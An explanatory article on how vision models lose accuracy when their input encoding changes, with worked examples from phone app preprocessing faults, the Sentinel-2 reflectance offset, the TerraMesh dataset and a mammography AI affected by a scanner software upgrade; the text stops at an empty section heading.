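# How trained vision models cope when their input encoding changes

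## What an input encoding is and how a trained model depends on it

A vision model is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns an answer, such as the name of an object or the probability that a scan shows a tumour. Developers train it on example pictures with their correct answers, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, often many millions of them, until the outputs agree with those answers. The numbers in the grid depend on the scene, but also on the lens, the sensor, the processing software, the file format and any arithmetic performed just before the model runs. The *input encoding* is the whole rule that turns a scene into the grid of numbers.

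Encodings often change after training, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner or an app developer switches to an image library that lists the colours in another order. The correct answers stay the same, but accuracy can drop close to the level of guessing. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, trained a network to recognise tumour tissue in microscope slides from one hospital, where it was right 99.3% of the time. On slides from four other hospitals, which stain and image their tissue differently, its average accuracy fell to 55.8%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

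### The setting in symbols

An encoding *g* turns a scene *s*, whose correct answer is *y*, into the input x = g(s) for a model *f*. Training adjusts the parameters of *f* so that f(g(s)) equals *y* for as many training scenes as possible. If the encoding later changes to g′, the same scene becomes x′ = g′(s), and a *frozen* model, whose parameters are no longer being updated, computes f(g′(s)). Training did not constrain this output, so it may be close to *y* or far from it. Pictures in the old encoding are called *source* data, and those in the new encoding are called *target* data.

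In a pure encoding change, the pairs (s, y) come from the same distribution before and after, so any fall in accuracy comes from g′ alone. Eastwood and colleagues use nearly the same setup, in which a mapping that depends on the environment turns a hidden description of the scene into an image. They reserve the term *measurement shift* for changes where restoring the features, the internal signals the model extracted from its source images, is enough. Their term is somewhat broader than "encoding change" because it also covers changes in lighting and weather, which could equally be treated as part of the scene.

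Accuracy can also fall because the scenes are different or because some answers have become more common. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) separates these cases by which probability has changed. Z is the patient's real anatomy, X is the image and Y is the diagnosis. An *acquisition shift* changes P(X|Z), the way anatomy turns into an image. A *population shift* changes P(Z), for instance through the patients' ages or diets, and a *prevalence shift* changes P(Y).

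A change in how common a disease is also needs a different remedy from a change in encoding. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. If half of the patients are sick, 90% of its positive results are correct. If only 1% are sick, about 8% are correct, even though neither the images nor the model has changed. Such a model needs its scores recalibrated, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) argues, but the way it processes pixels needs no repair.

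In real data, the input encoding seldom changes alone. Castro and colleagues imagine a model trained on high-resolution 3-tesla brain scans of mostly older patients, which a clinic then runs on ordinary 1.5-tesla scans of its own patients, so both the scanner and the population change. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes an actual case in dermatology, where the training pictures came from clinics in the United States and the test pictures from Australia and New Zealand, with different devices, patients and disease prevalence. Eastwood and colleagues mention that patient populations also differ between the hospitals that produced the tumour slides above. The fall from 99.3% to 55.8% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the encoding change, unless the other differences improved the model's performance.

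The usual term for a change in inputs, *covariate shift*, does not fit many encoding changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) applies the term to both new scanners and new patient populations, and defines it as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Many encoding changes also change P(Y|X). If light and dark are swapped, for example, a pixel value of 0.8 represents what 0.2 used to represent, so the same grid of numbers can have a different correct answer than it had in training.

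### Kinds of encoding change

Value changes look like the mildest group. For a pixel value *v* between 0 and 1, a gain multiplies *v*, an offset adds a constant to it, and contrast reversal replaces it with 1 − *v*. Simple arithmetic undoes each of these. Channel swaps affect colour pictures, which hold three numbers per pixel. Some software stores these numbers in the order red, green, blue and some in the order blue, green, red. A model trained on one order will run on the other without an error message. Swapping the channels back restores the original exactly.

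Geometric changes move values around the grid. Mirroring an image or rotating it by a quarter turn changes only the position of each value. Rotating it by ten degrees loses some information, because the software has to interpolate between pixels and the corners fall outside the frame. Moving the camera produces a picture that no rearrangement of the old pixels could give, because near objects shift further across the picture than distant ones and previously hidden surfaces come into view.

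Other changes are lossy, meaning that different scenes end up as the same numbers. For example, adding 0.3 to every pixel and capping the results at 1 turns both 0.8 and 0.9 into 1. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space. Blur is a borderline case. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats Gaussian blur as invertible and pixelation as not, which is mathematically correct. In an actual file, though, blur can shrink fine detail to less than the step between adjacent values a pixel can take. Rounding then removes the detail, and sharpening cannot restore it.

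Models can be sensitive to such processing even when it is irrelevant to their task. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied general-purpose networks that turn each picture into a list of numbers so that it can be compared with others. The measured similarity between two pictures depended on what they showed, but also on their JPEG compression and the model of camera used.

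An experiment by Eastwood and colleagues suggests that the lossy changes are not the most harmful. They trained a small network on white-on-black handwritten characters in 47 classes, then altered the test images in 13 ways. The table gives four of these. The one they call "Inverse" appears, from its name, to swap light and dark.

| Alteration | Frozen model | After adaptation without labels |
|---|---|---|
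| None | 89.4% | – |
| Inverse | 5.6% | 88.3% |
| Impulse noise | 36.8% | 86.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 45.1% | 86.0% |
| Shot noise | 78.5% | 87.0% |

Shot noise, which destroys information, lowered the frozen model's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Inversion left the model barely above the 2% accuracy expected from random guessing, even though it destroys no information. The model was also highly confident in its wrong answers, and under inversion the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 65 points.

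The right-hand column shows accuracy after Eastwood and colleagues adapted the network to the altered images. They had saved histograms of the network's internal signals on source data, and they adjusted the network, starting from its first layers, until its signals on the altered images had similar histograms. Accuracy under inversion returned to within about one point of the original. This was slightly higher than for the two kinds of noise or the blur, which fits the idea that the noisy and blurred images had lost information. However, Eastwood and colleagues used labelled target images to choose settings such as the learning rate, and somebody facing a new scanner would often have none.

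### How a model can fail with the information intact

Take the smallest possible case, a detector that reads two pixels. It multiplies each by 0.5, adds the results and subtracts 0.5, and a score above zero counts as a positive finding. In the usual terms it has weights 0.5 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5. For pixels 0.6 and 0.8 the score is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.2.

Now somebody changes the preprocessing so that pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Both ranges are common. Each value *v* becomes 2v − 1, so the same two pixels arrive as 0.2 and 0.6, and the score is

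0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1.

The detector's result is now negative, even though the scene and the detector haven't changed and adding 1 to each new value and halving the sum recovers the original. The detector used to fire when the average of the two original pixels exceeded 0.5. After the rescaling, it fires only when that average exceeds 0.75, so it gives the wrong answer for every picture with an average above 0.5 and up to 0.75.

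Two repairs work equally well. A programmer can undo the change in front of the detector by computing (x′ + 1)/2. Or the detector can absorb the correction: putting (x′ + 1)/2 into the old formula gives new weights of 0.25 and 0.25 and a bias of 0, and

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0 = +0.2,

exactly the old score. A half-repair is instructive too. If one keeps the old weights and only sets the bias to 0, the score becomes +0.4. The sign is right for this picture and for every other, but all scores are twice what they were, so anyone who reads them as degrees of certainty, or applies a *decision threshold* (the score above which an output counts as positive) other than zero, will be misled.

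Contrast reversal is worse for this detector. The pixels become 0.4 and 0.2, the score becomes −0.2, and every other score also changes sign. Adjusting the bias cannot fix this, because bright pictures now score lower than dark ones. The weights would have to become negative. Swapping the two pixels, however, would have no effect, since both weights are equal. How much damage a change does therefore depends on both the change and the weights.

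The argument carries over to larger models. If the new input is an invertible function *h* of the old one, then a model that first applies the inverse of *h* and then *f* gives exactly the old answers. Such a model always exists, and the frozen *f* is simply not it. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with two layers. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix B and sets negative results to zero, and the second takes a weighted sum of what remains. If the encoding change multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, then replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels it and brings the error back to zero. (An offset like the one in the example fits the scheme once the bias counts as a weight on a constant input of 1.)

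Changing only the second layer may not be enough to adapt a model to a new encoding, because the first layer can discard information that is still present in the input. For example, suppose a first-layer unit passes on positive pixel values and outputs zero for negative ones. If the new encoding makes all values negative, the unit outputs zero for every picture, and later layers can't use its output to tell the pictures apart.

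### Layers, patches and where the encoding enters

A *layer* is one stage of computation in a network. It computes weighted sums of its input numbers, usually applies a simple non-linear step such as setting negatives to zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Early layers respond to features such as edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes and finally to the classes.

The early layers of a convolutional network use *convolution*. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Because the weights are the same at every position, an edge produces the same response on the left of the picture as on the right. This gives the network built-in tolerance to sideways shifts, but to very few other changes. In the character network of Eastwood and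 colleagues, the first layer has 64 filters, each with 75 weights (five pixels by five, with three colour channels). If red and blue are swapped, 25 of those weights multiply blue values instead of red, and another 25 multiply red values instead of blue. Mirroring the picture also matters, because a filter tuned to strokes that lean left will respond differently to their mirror images.

A *vision transformer* first cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and unrolls each patch into a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The same matrix then turns each list into a vector, a step called the *patch embedding*. The model adds a code for the patch's position to each vector, and later layers compare the patches and combine information from them. The embedding matrix therefore depends on colour order, value range and the arrangement of pixels within a patch, while the position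 codes depend on where the patches lie in the picture.

In both designs, the model applies its first layer's weights directly to the encoding, and a mismatch there spreads to later layers. Eastwood and colleagues measured this on one of their alterations, which gives the characters a new texture and background. The alteration moved the signals in every layer far from their usual distribution. When the researchers adapted only the first layer, the signals in all the later layers returned nearly to normal. Many networks rescale their signals between layers using means and variances stored from training, called *normalisation statistics*, which can also be out of date after an encoding change.

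### What can guide a correction

A repair requires information about g′, and the easiest source is documentation. If a file header or release note states that values now run from −1 to 1, one line of code can convert them back to the original range before they reach the model, and the model's parameters can stay frozen. This works only when somebody wrote the change down, somebody else read it, and the change has an inverse.

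Failing that, the new images themselves can provide evidence of the change. Eastwood and colleagues give a toy example in which source inputs form two clumps, around −1 and +1, and the model classifies them by sign. An offset of 2 moves the clumps to +1 and +3, so the model calls everything positive. The shift is visible without labels, provided the mix of scenes stays the same. The mix differed in one set of object pictures, where cars made up 8% of the source data and 19% of the target data. When Eastwood and colleagues balanced the classes, the accuracy of their histogram-matching method rose from 73.7% to 82.8%. Some changes, including certain rotations, leave such statistics exactly the same.

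*Test-time adaptation* means changing a deployed model using only the unlabelled images it has to classify. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, list several signals that these methods extract from the images. One is the model's confidence, usually measured by *entropy*, which is how spread out its predicted probabilities are. Others are how well its answers agree across altered copies of an image, how well it fills in hidden parts of an image, and its own guesses, reused as labels. These signals all stand in for the correct answer, and Niu and colleagues warn that a method that relies on confidence can reinforce confident mistakes or make the model *collapse*, so that it gives nearly the same few answers to every image.

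*Fine-tuning* trains some or all of the model's parameters further on labelled images in the new encoding. The labels tie the new input values directly to correct answers, so this method relies least on the model's existing predictions. But someone has to supply the labels, and Castro and colleagues point out that images in routine clinical use arrive without them. Without labels, a hospital may also not know that the model's accuracy has fallen.

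The last signal is *embodied feedback*, which comes from acting. A robot whose camera has moved might reach for a cup and close its gripper a few centimetres to the left of it. The miss shows both that something is wrong and in which direction. Niu and colleagues group feedback from the environment with feedback from software tools and users. They judge that such feedback can be closer to the actual task than a model's own confidence, but that it involves delay, requires access and sometimes takes human effort. A classifier on a server gets no such feedback unless someone builds a way to deliver it. It can still receive documentation and labels, so showing that unlabelled images are sometimes insufficient does not establish that being unable to act limits what a model can recover.

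## Swapped colour channels in apps and shifted pixel values from a satellite

Even when one line of code would undo an encoding change, someone first has to notice the change and work out which images it affects. Phone apps are a good example, because the people who write an app often didn't train the model inside it.

### Preprocessing faults in phone apps

An app that names the objects in a photograph has to repeat the preprocessing used in training. It extracts the red, green and blue values from the camera's data, shrinks the picture to the model's input size and converts the values from whole numbers between 0 and 255 to the model's range. Popular models differ in their channel order and value range. MobileNet takes red-green-blue pictures with values from −1 to 1, VGG takes blue-green-red pictures, and DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1.

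In *ML-EXRAY*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) measured what happens when an app gets one of these steps wrong. They ran well-known classifiers, including versions of MobileNet, Inception, DenseNet and ResNet, in Android apps and replaced the camera feed with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. Each test introduced one fault. The ranges below span the models tested.

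| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method (e.g. bilinear instead of area averaging) | 1–3% |
| Blue-green-red order instead of red-green-blue | 7–19% |
| Values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | up to 20% |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The wrong value range halves the contrast and brightens the picture, but the model still recognises many objects. Swapped colours leave the outlines intact, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that the drop in performance depends on how much a model relies on structure rather than absolute pixel values. Rotation did the most harm, even though most of these models had been trained on randomly rotated or flipped pictures. In object detection, where a model must also locate each object, wrong channel order and wrong value range lowered the usual score by at most 4%, and a different resizing method lowered it by only 0.1%.

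Qiu and colleagues chose these faults after talking to engineers who ship such apps, so the experiment measures how much damage each fault does, but not how often it occurs.

These faults produce no error message, because the altered picture still has the expected size, numerical format and three numbers per pixel. The developer may also have no way of knowing which convention is right, because the conversion often happens deep inside the training software and even the model's author may not know about it.

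### Replaying the same pictures through a reference pipeline

To find such faults, Qiu and colleagues record the pictures that enter the app and run them again on a workstation through a "reference pipeline", whose preprocessing code is known to match the training code. If the app's accuracy is lower, they compare the two pipelines layer by layer. For each layer, they divide the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of outputs by the range of that layer's outputs, so that layers with large and small values can be compared.

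If the app's input to the model differs from the reference, the preprocessing is the likely cause. The developer can then test the likely mistakes one at a time. To test for swapped channels, a short script exchanges red and blue in the app's input and compares it with the reference again. If the two now match, the channels were swapped, and exchanging them fixes the fault. This works because there are few common mistakes and a script can test for each. The comparison needs no labels, although the initial accuracy check does.

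Faults inside the model look different from preprocessing faults. When Qiu and colleagues ran a version of MobileNet v2 that stored its numbers as 8-bit integers, the first large discrepancy appeared at the second layer. A bug in the phone software's fast routine for one kind of convolution caused it, so changing the preprocessing would not have helped.

With this method, checking the preprocessing took 4 lines of code instead of 25, and logging added at most 3 milliseconds per frame. However, it requires a correct reference pipeline. App developers often have to write one themselves and may build the same wrong assumption into it, so Qiu and colleagues supply reference pipelines for widely used models. Replay also cannot reveal a change that happened before the recording. If a phone maker replaces the lens, both routes receive the same altered pictures, so comparing them shows no difference.

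### When two libraries read the same file differently

Even an app with the right channel order, value range and orientation can give its model slightly different numbers. *SYSNOISE* (2023) tests three causes. The first is JPEG decoding. A JPEG file stores each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns, and libraries differ in how precisely they add these up, so the tests cover four decoders. The other two causes are resizing, tested with 11 methods from two libraries, and converting from red-green-blue to a video colour format and back.

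For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 76.4% accuracy, a different decoder lowered accuracy by about 1 point and the worst resizing method by 1.7 points, which agrees with the 1–3% that Qiu and colleagues found. Smaller networks lost more accuracy. MCUNet, built for microcontrollers, lost 9.3 points under the worst resizing method. The effect also depended on architecture. The colour conversion lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for ResNet-50 and by 1.2 points for Swin-Tiny, a kind of vision transformer.

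The largest losses in *SYSNOISE* come from combining several mismatches. MCUNet lost 9.97 points, and a detector built on ResNet-50 lost 10.67 of its 37.36 points of mean average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately. Much of the detector's loss is unrelated to its input encoding, because the combination also includes changes inside the network and in how the boxes are calculated. Changing only the decoder barely lowered the detector's score, and changing only the resizing method lowered it by at most 3.15 points.

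The usual robustness methods gave limited protection. Data augmentation, which alters training pictures at random, made ResNet-50 less sensitive to the decoder but more sensitive to resizing. Training on deliberately disturbed pictures increased the losses for most mismatches. Tent, a test-time adaptation method that makes a model's predictions more confident, increased the average loss caused by a changed decoder from about 1 point to 4.8 points.

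Training on the alternative resizing methods themselves worked better. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored 76.6% with that method and as low as 72.1% with others. Picking a method at random during training kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods tested. This requires retraining and covers only the methods included in training. A developer who still has the original file can instead decode and resize it with the library used in training. This is often the only exact fix, because a shrunken image doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original.

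### Newer models and hosted services

Resizing can still cause most of the error in recent systems. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) applies models trained on hospital ultrasound to images from a low-cost handheld probe. Stretching each image to the model's input shape gave an average error of 49.45 mm in head circumference. Letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the empty space with padding, reduced this to 16.59 mm on the same images and models. The stretched images gave too small a value every time, because squashing a head along one axis shortens the ellipse that the software fits to it. Even with the best preprocessing, the handheld probe's error was still 6.9 times the hospital device's.

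Orientation also still matters. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests models that match pictures to written descriptions. One of the newer models, a SigLIP 2 model, scored 64.1% on pictures with varied backgrounds, 63.3% on mirrored pictures and 48.1% on upside-down pictures.

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and many of them divide a picture into a number of pieces that depends on its size. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) points out that a small resize can therefore change both the pixels and how the model divides them, and cites evidence that blank padding alone can change accuracy. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) tests ten such models on padded and resized pictures. Human reviewers rated the padded pictures as unchanged in meaning, and found that resizing occasionally blurred pictures but rarely removed anything relevant. For seven of the ten models, initially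 wrong answers were more likely to change if the original picture was small.

Users of a hosted model don't control part of the encoding. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) compares commercial services that shrink large photographs, each by its own rule, before the model receives them. A user who knows the rule can't recover the lost detail but can plan ahead. The paper proposes a check that uses the image size and the service's rule to work out whether a detail, such as a character 16 pixels tall, will still be readable. If it will, the user can send the whole picture.

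For models that developers run themselves, the simplest precaution is to ship the preprocessing with the model. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) describes a system in which one shared function pads, resizes and rescales every picture, so preprocessing is the same whether the picture arrives through a web service, a batch test or a direct call. This doesn't help if the pixel values in the incoming files change meaning, as they did for users of a European satellite programme in 2022.

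### Why ESA added 1,000 to every pixel

Sentinel-2 is a group of European Space Agency (ESA) satellites that photograph the Earth's land surface in 13 bands, or ranges of wavelength, some of them invisible to people. Users mostly want the reflectance, the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. ESA stores it as a whole number. Until January 2022, that number was the reflectance multiplied by 10,000, so a stored value of 3,000 meant a reflectance of 0.3.

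ESA calls each numbered version of its processing configuration a processing baseline. New baselines are routine, and ESA's *Processing Baseline* page lists eleven between November 2015 and March 2021 for the top-of-atmosphere reflectance product, including one that ESA replaced after six days because its bands were misaligned. Baseline 04.00, introduced on 25 January 2022, changed the meaning of the stored values.

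The reason was dark surfaces such as deep water. Sensor noise and the correction for the atmosphere can push their calculated reflectance slightly below zero. As Jan, in *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*, explained on ESA's user forum, where he signs as a Sentinel-2 technical manager, the old format could not hold negative numbers. The software raised them to the lowest permitted value, and the differences between them disappeared. ESA now adds 1,000 to every value before storing it, so a reflectance of −0.006 becomes 940. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, a guide to making maps from satellite data, give the new conversion:

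reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000.

A forum user noticed that the formula in ESA's product specification was missing its brackets. Taken literally, that version turns a stored value of 4,000 into 4,000 − 1,000/10,000 = 3,999.9 instead of (4,000 − 1,000)/10,000 = 0.3.

The effect on a common calculation shows how misleading the old rule becomes. The normalised difference vegetation index, or NDVI, compares near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, with red light, which they absorb:

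NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

A green field with old stored values of 3,000 and 500 has an index of 2,500 / 3,500 = 0.71. In the new encoding, the same field has values of 4,000 and 1,500, and a program that ignores the offset calculates 2,500 / 5,500 = 0.45. The offset of 1,000 cancels in the subtraction but adds 2,000 to the sum. The 0.45 doesn't look like an error, because sparser vegetation could produce it.

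The error is also larger for darker ground. A shaded field with old values of 600 and 100 has the same true index of 0.71, but ignoring the offset gives 500 / 2,700 = 0.19. The index can't be corrected afterwards if only the index was saved, because the correction depends on the two original brightnesses. One forum user had this kind of problem while mapping bare ground with an NDVI threshold taken from fieldwork. Switching on the offset option in ESA's software made no difference to the images he exported. He then subtracted 1,000 from each band himself, set negative results to zero and got more reasonable values.

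### Subtracting the offset in code

Microsoft warns users of Planetary Computer, its online catalogue of satellite data, that a model trained on old images will give incorrect results on unadjusted new ones. Microsoft also publishes a short Python function that converts new images to the old encoding.

1. It sets the cutoff date to 25 January 2022 and the offset to 1,000, and lists the names of the 13 bands.
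2. It selects the images up to the cutoff and leaves them unchanged.
3. It checks which of the listed bands the data actually contain. A file may also hold other layers, such as an estimate of haze, and these must keep their values.
4. It takes the later images and sets their other layers aside.
5. In the remaining bands, `clip(offset)` raises every value below 1,000 to exactly 1,000.
6. It subtracts 1,000 from these bands.
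7. It puts the bands and the other layers back together in their original order, and then joins the old and new images into one time series.

The clipping in step 5 makes the conversion irreversible, as a few example values show.

| Stored value in the new image | Reflectance | After clipping | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.30 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.05 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
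| 940 | −0.006 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0 (missing data) | – | 1,000 | 0 |

The function discards the information that ESA changed the format to preserve. This is reasonable for a model trained on old images, which had lost that information too. But ESA also uses 0 to mark missing data, so a very dark lake can have the same raw values as a gap in the image. Jan first advised users to set negative values to 0 so that they would count as unreliable, but in a later reply he preferred to keep them negative and flag them. A program that follows the later advice should separate out the missing pixels first, then subtract without clipping.

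Applying the function twice is as harmful as not applying it at all. Suppose somebody has already restored the green field to 3,000 and 500. A second pass reduces the 3,000 to 2,000, and it raises the 500 to 1,000 before reducing it to 0. The index becomes 2,000 / 2,000 = 1, as if the field were perfect vegetation. Without clipping, the second pass would give 2,000 and −500, and an index of 2,500 / 1,500 = 1.67. A simple range check would catch 1.67, which is well outside the index's expected range, but it would miss the clipped result because 1 is still an allowed value.

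Users can easily subtract the offset twice, because some platforms correct the images before users download them. According to Sialelli and colleagues, Google Earth Engine offers some Sentinel-2 collections with the offset already subtracted and others that still contain it. Swapped colour channels carry a similar risk, because exchanging red and blue a second time restores the wrong order.

### Why the acquisition date is the wrong key

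Planetary Computer's function selects images to correct by the date they were taken. This was reliable in 2022, but ESA has since reprocessed its historical archive, finishing in 2024 according to Sialelli and colleagues. ESA used baseline 05.00 for images taken up to the end of 2021 and 05.10 for those from 2022 and 2023. Both versions include the offset, so an image from 2018 can now contain the extra 1,000.

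Planetary Computer's own example shows the problem. Its "old" image, acquired on 6 January 2022, has baseline 03.00 and no offset, while ESA's reprocessed version of the same image has the offset. The two files share an acquisition date, and the function would leave both unchanged, although only the first is in the old encoding. Sialelli and colleagues therefore advise users to read the processing baseline from each file's metadata, and to subtract 1,000 from the pixel values if the baseline is 04.00 or higher and the platform has not already done so.

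*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) reports still following the older practice, subtracting the offset from all Planetary Computer images taken after 25 January 2022. This is correct as long as the platform's older images are the original files, but wrong for any that it has replaced with reprocessed ones.

Landsat, the American satellite programme, made a comparable change. In its earlier collection, reflectance was the stored value times 0.0001. In the current one, it is the stored value times 0.0000275, minus 0.2. A program that applies the old rule to new files turns a reflectance of 0.3 into 1.82. This mistake is easier to spot, since land surfaces rarely have a reflectance above 1. The marker for missing data also changed, from −9,999 to 0. The new rule converts 0 to a reflectance of −0.2, which can be mistaken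 for an ordinary dark pixel.

Sialelli and colleagues recommend saving the processing version with every image, because the same scene downloaded at different times can have different pixel values. They also warn that a mismatch between training and later use can produce a map that looks plausible but is wrong, and that only a comparison with independent reference data can reveal the error.

### Mixed encodings in the TerraMesh dataset

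Training data can contain both encodings. TerraMesh is a collection of more than nine million sets of satellite images, each set showing one place, and researchers used it to train TerraMind, a general-purpose model for Earth observation. The dataset's paper says its makers removed the offset from images taken after the change. A blog post by nilsleh, *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh*, disputes that this made the data consistent. He became suspicious when his training loss fluctuated regularly and his model did worse than expected on another dataset.

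He plotted the lowest value in each image against its date and found a sharp break on 24 January 2022. Before that date the minimum was usually around 0. Afterwards it fell as low as −1,000, the result of subtracting 1,000 from pixels that contained no data. The earlier images were also brighter on average in all twelve bands, by between 722 and 966 units.

It is surprising that the earlier images are the brighter ones. If TerraMesh's makers had forgotten to remove the offset, the later images would be brighter. If they had removed it only from images that carried it, the two groups would have similar averages. Brighter early images would be expected if the makers used an archive that ESA had already partly reprocessed and chose by date which images to correct. They would then have subtracted 1,000 from the later images and left the offset in many of the earlier ones.

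The published averages allow a rough check. The band labelled B11 is the darkest and varies least between scenes. In the later images it has a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 103, and in the earlier ones a mean of 792 and a standard deviation of 443. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the earlier images contains an extra 1,000 and that the scenes are otherwise alike. The difference in means gives p = 0.754. The standard deviation should then be

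√(103² + 0.754 × 0.246 × 1,000²) ≈ 443,

which is the value in the table. The agreement could be a coincidence, and only the files' metadata could settle the matter. But it suggests that about three quarters of the early images had the offset and one quarter did not.

nilsleh's repair adds 1,000 to every image taken on or after 24 January 2022, limits the results to between 0 and 10,000, and recalculates the averages used for rescaling. If the estimate above is right, this brings the later images into line with most of the earlier ones, but leaves the remaining quarter of those earlier images 1,000 units too low. A correction based on the processing baseline would handle both kinds of early image correctly.

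### Why correcting the data made little difference to EO-VAE

*EO-VAE* (Lehmann, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compresses a satellite image into a compact code and rebuilds the image from it. The researchers trained the model on part of TerraMesh, once with the data as published and once with a corrected version. The blog and the model's source code belong to the same account, so the two reports of the inconsistency are not independent. In a further test, the researchers froze EO-VAE and trained a second model to sharpen Sentinel-2 images using its codes. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the output is closer to the correct image.

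| Task | Trained on published data | Trained on corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding Sentinel-2 images | 42.80 dB | 37.58 dB |
| Rebuilding radar images | 37.23 dB | 35.22 dB |
| Sharpening Sentinel-2 images | 21.60 dB | 22.17 dB |

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the correction had no statistically significant effect on the results. They give one value per setting, without a measure of how much results vary between training runs, so the claim is hard to assess. The fall of 5 decibels in the first row is not small. But the radar score also fell, even though the correction did not alter the radar images, so chance differences between the two training runs may explain part of the change.

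The first row has another weakness. Before training, the researchers rescaled each band by its mean and standard deviation, which they recalculated for the corrected data. If removing the inconsistency made the standard deviations smaller, the two models' targets would be scaled differently, and the same error in reflectance would count as a larger error for the model trained on corrected data.

There are also good reasons to expect a small effect. Each version of EO-VAE was tested on data like its training data, so a model trained on mixed encodings encountered no new encoding in its test. In most bands, an offset of 1,000 is only about half to four fifths of a standard deviation. Reconstruction is more forgiving than classification, because a model that reproduces its input can correctly carry a uniform brightness shift through to the output, whereas a classifier has to give the same answer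 with and without the shift. In the sharpening test, the second model could adjust during its own training to whatever codes EO-VAE produced.

The result therefore doesn't contradict Planetary Computer's warning, which concerns a model trained on one encoding and applied to the other. To test the warning, one would train a classifier on images without the offset, freeze it, and run it on the same test images with and without 1,000 added to the pixel values. Lehmann and colleagues didn't do this, and Planetary Computer gives no accuracy figures with its warning.

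## A mammography software update and how such a change can be detected

ESA published a formula for removing its offset, but hospitals get no such formula when a manufacturer updates the software in their X-ray machines. The people running an AI on the images may not even know about the update. In a breast screening service in north-east Scotland, one update roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI picked out for further tests, although nobody had changed the AI and the human readers picked out about as many women as before.

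In UK breast screening, a machine takes four X-ray images of each woman, two people read them, and a third usually settles disagreements. If the images look suspicious, the service *recalls* the woman for further tests. Researchers in Aberdeen tested how Kheiron's commercial AI, Mia, would have done as a reader by running it on stored images from 55,916 screenings between April 2016 and March 2019. The service had recalled 5.0% of these women and confirmed 450 cancers.

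Mia gives each screen a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold. At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, it detected 438 of the 450 cancers but recommended recalling 47.7% of the women. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in all five Scottish units. The researchers gave the company a sample of screens with known outcomes, which it used to choose a new threshold of 0.2938.

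### A jump on a different date at each machine

The new threshold lowered the recall rate, but the rate rose suddenly on four of the five machines partway through the study. Each mammogram file has a header that records the machine's software version. The researchers found from these headers that the jumps coincided with an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Scanner software | Mia's monthly recall rate | First human reader's monthly recall rate |
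|---|---|---|
| Version 1.7 | 8.3–13.2% | 3.8–6.9% |
| Version 1.8 | 23.8–38.6% | 2.5–7.9% |

The four machines received the upgrade at different times, which makes other explanations unlikely. A change in the invited population, for example, would probably have affected all the machines at once. The first reader found 85.4% of the cancers before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, so people could still read the images well.

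The upgrade included several enhancements that could affect the images, and the researchers don't say which one mattered, so they had no known offset to subtract. Comparing against a reference pipeline would not have helped either, because the images had changed before they reached the AI.

Kheiron instead set two thresholds, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The service had found few cancers since the upgrade, so the researchers supplied 35 extra cancer cases to make the second threshold less dependent on chance. They then tested both thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them.

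| Reader | Cancers found, out of 303 | Other women correctly cleared | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 (98.3%) | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 277 (91.4%) | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 261 (86.1%) | 95.2% | 5.4% |

The new thresholds reduced the number of recalls from 21,929 to 5,896, but also made Mia miss 21 more cancers. Part of this reduction comes from adjusting Mia to the scanner model rather than to the upgrade. The resulting recall rate of 13.0% is still above the UK limit of 9%, although that limit applies to double reading with a third reader, and Kheiron recommends combining Mia with human readers. Mia also picked out 47 of the 138 *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds.

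### What a new threshold can repair

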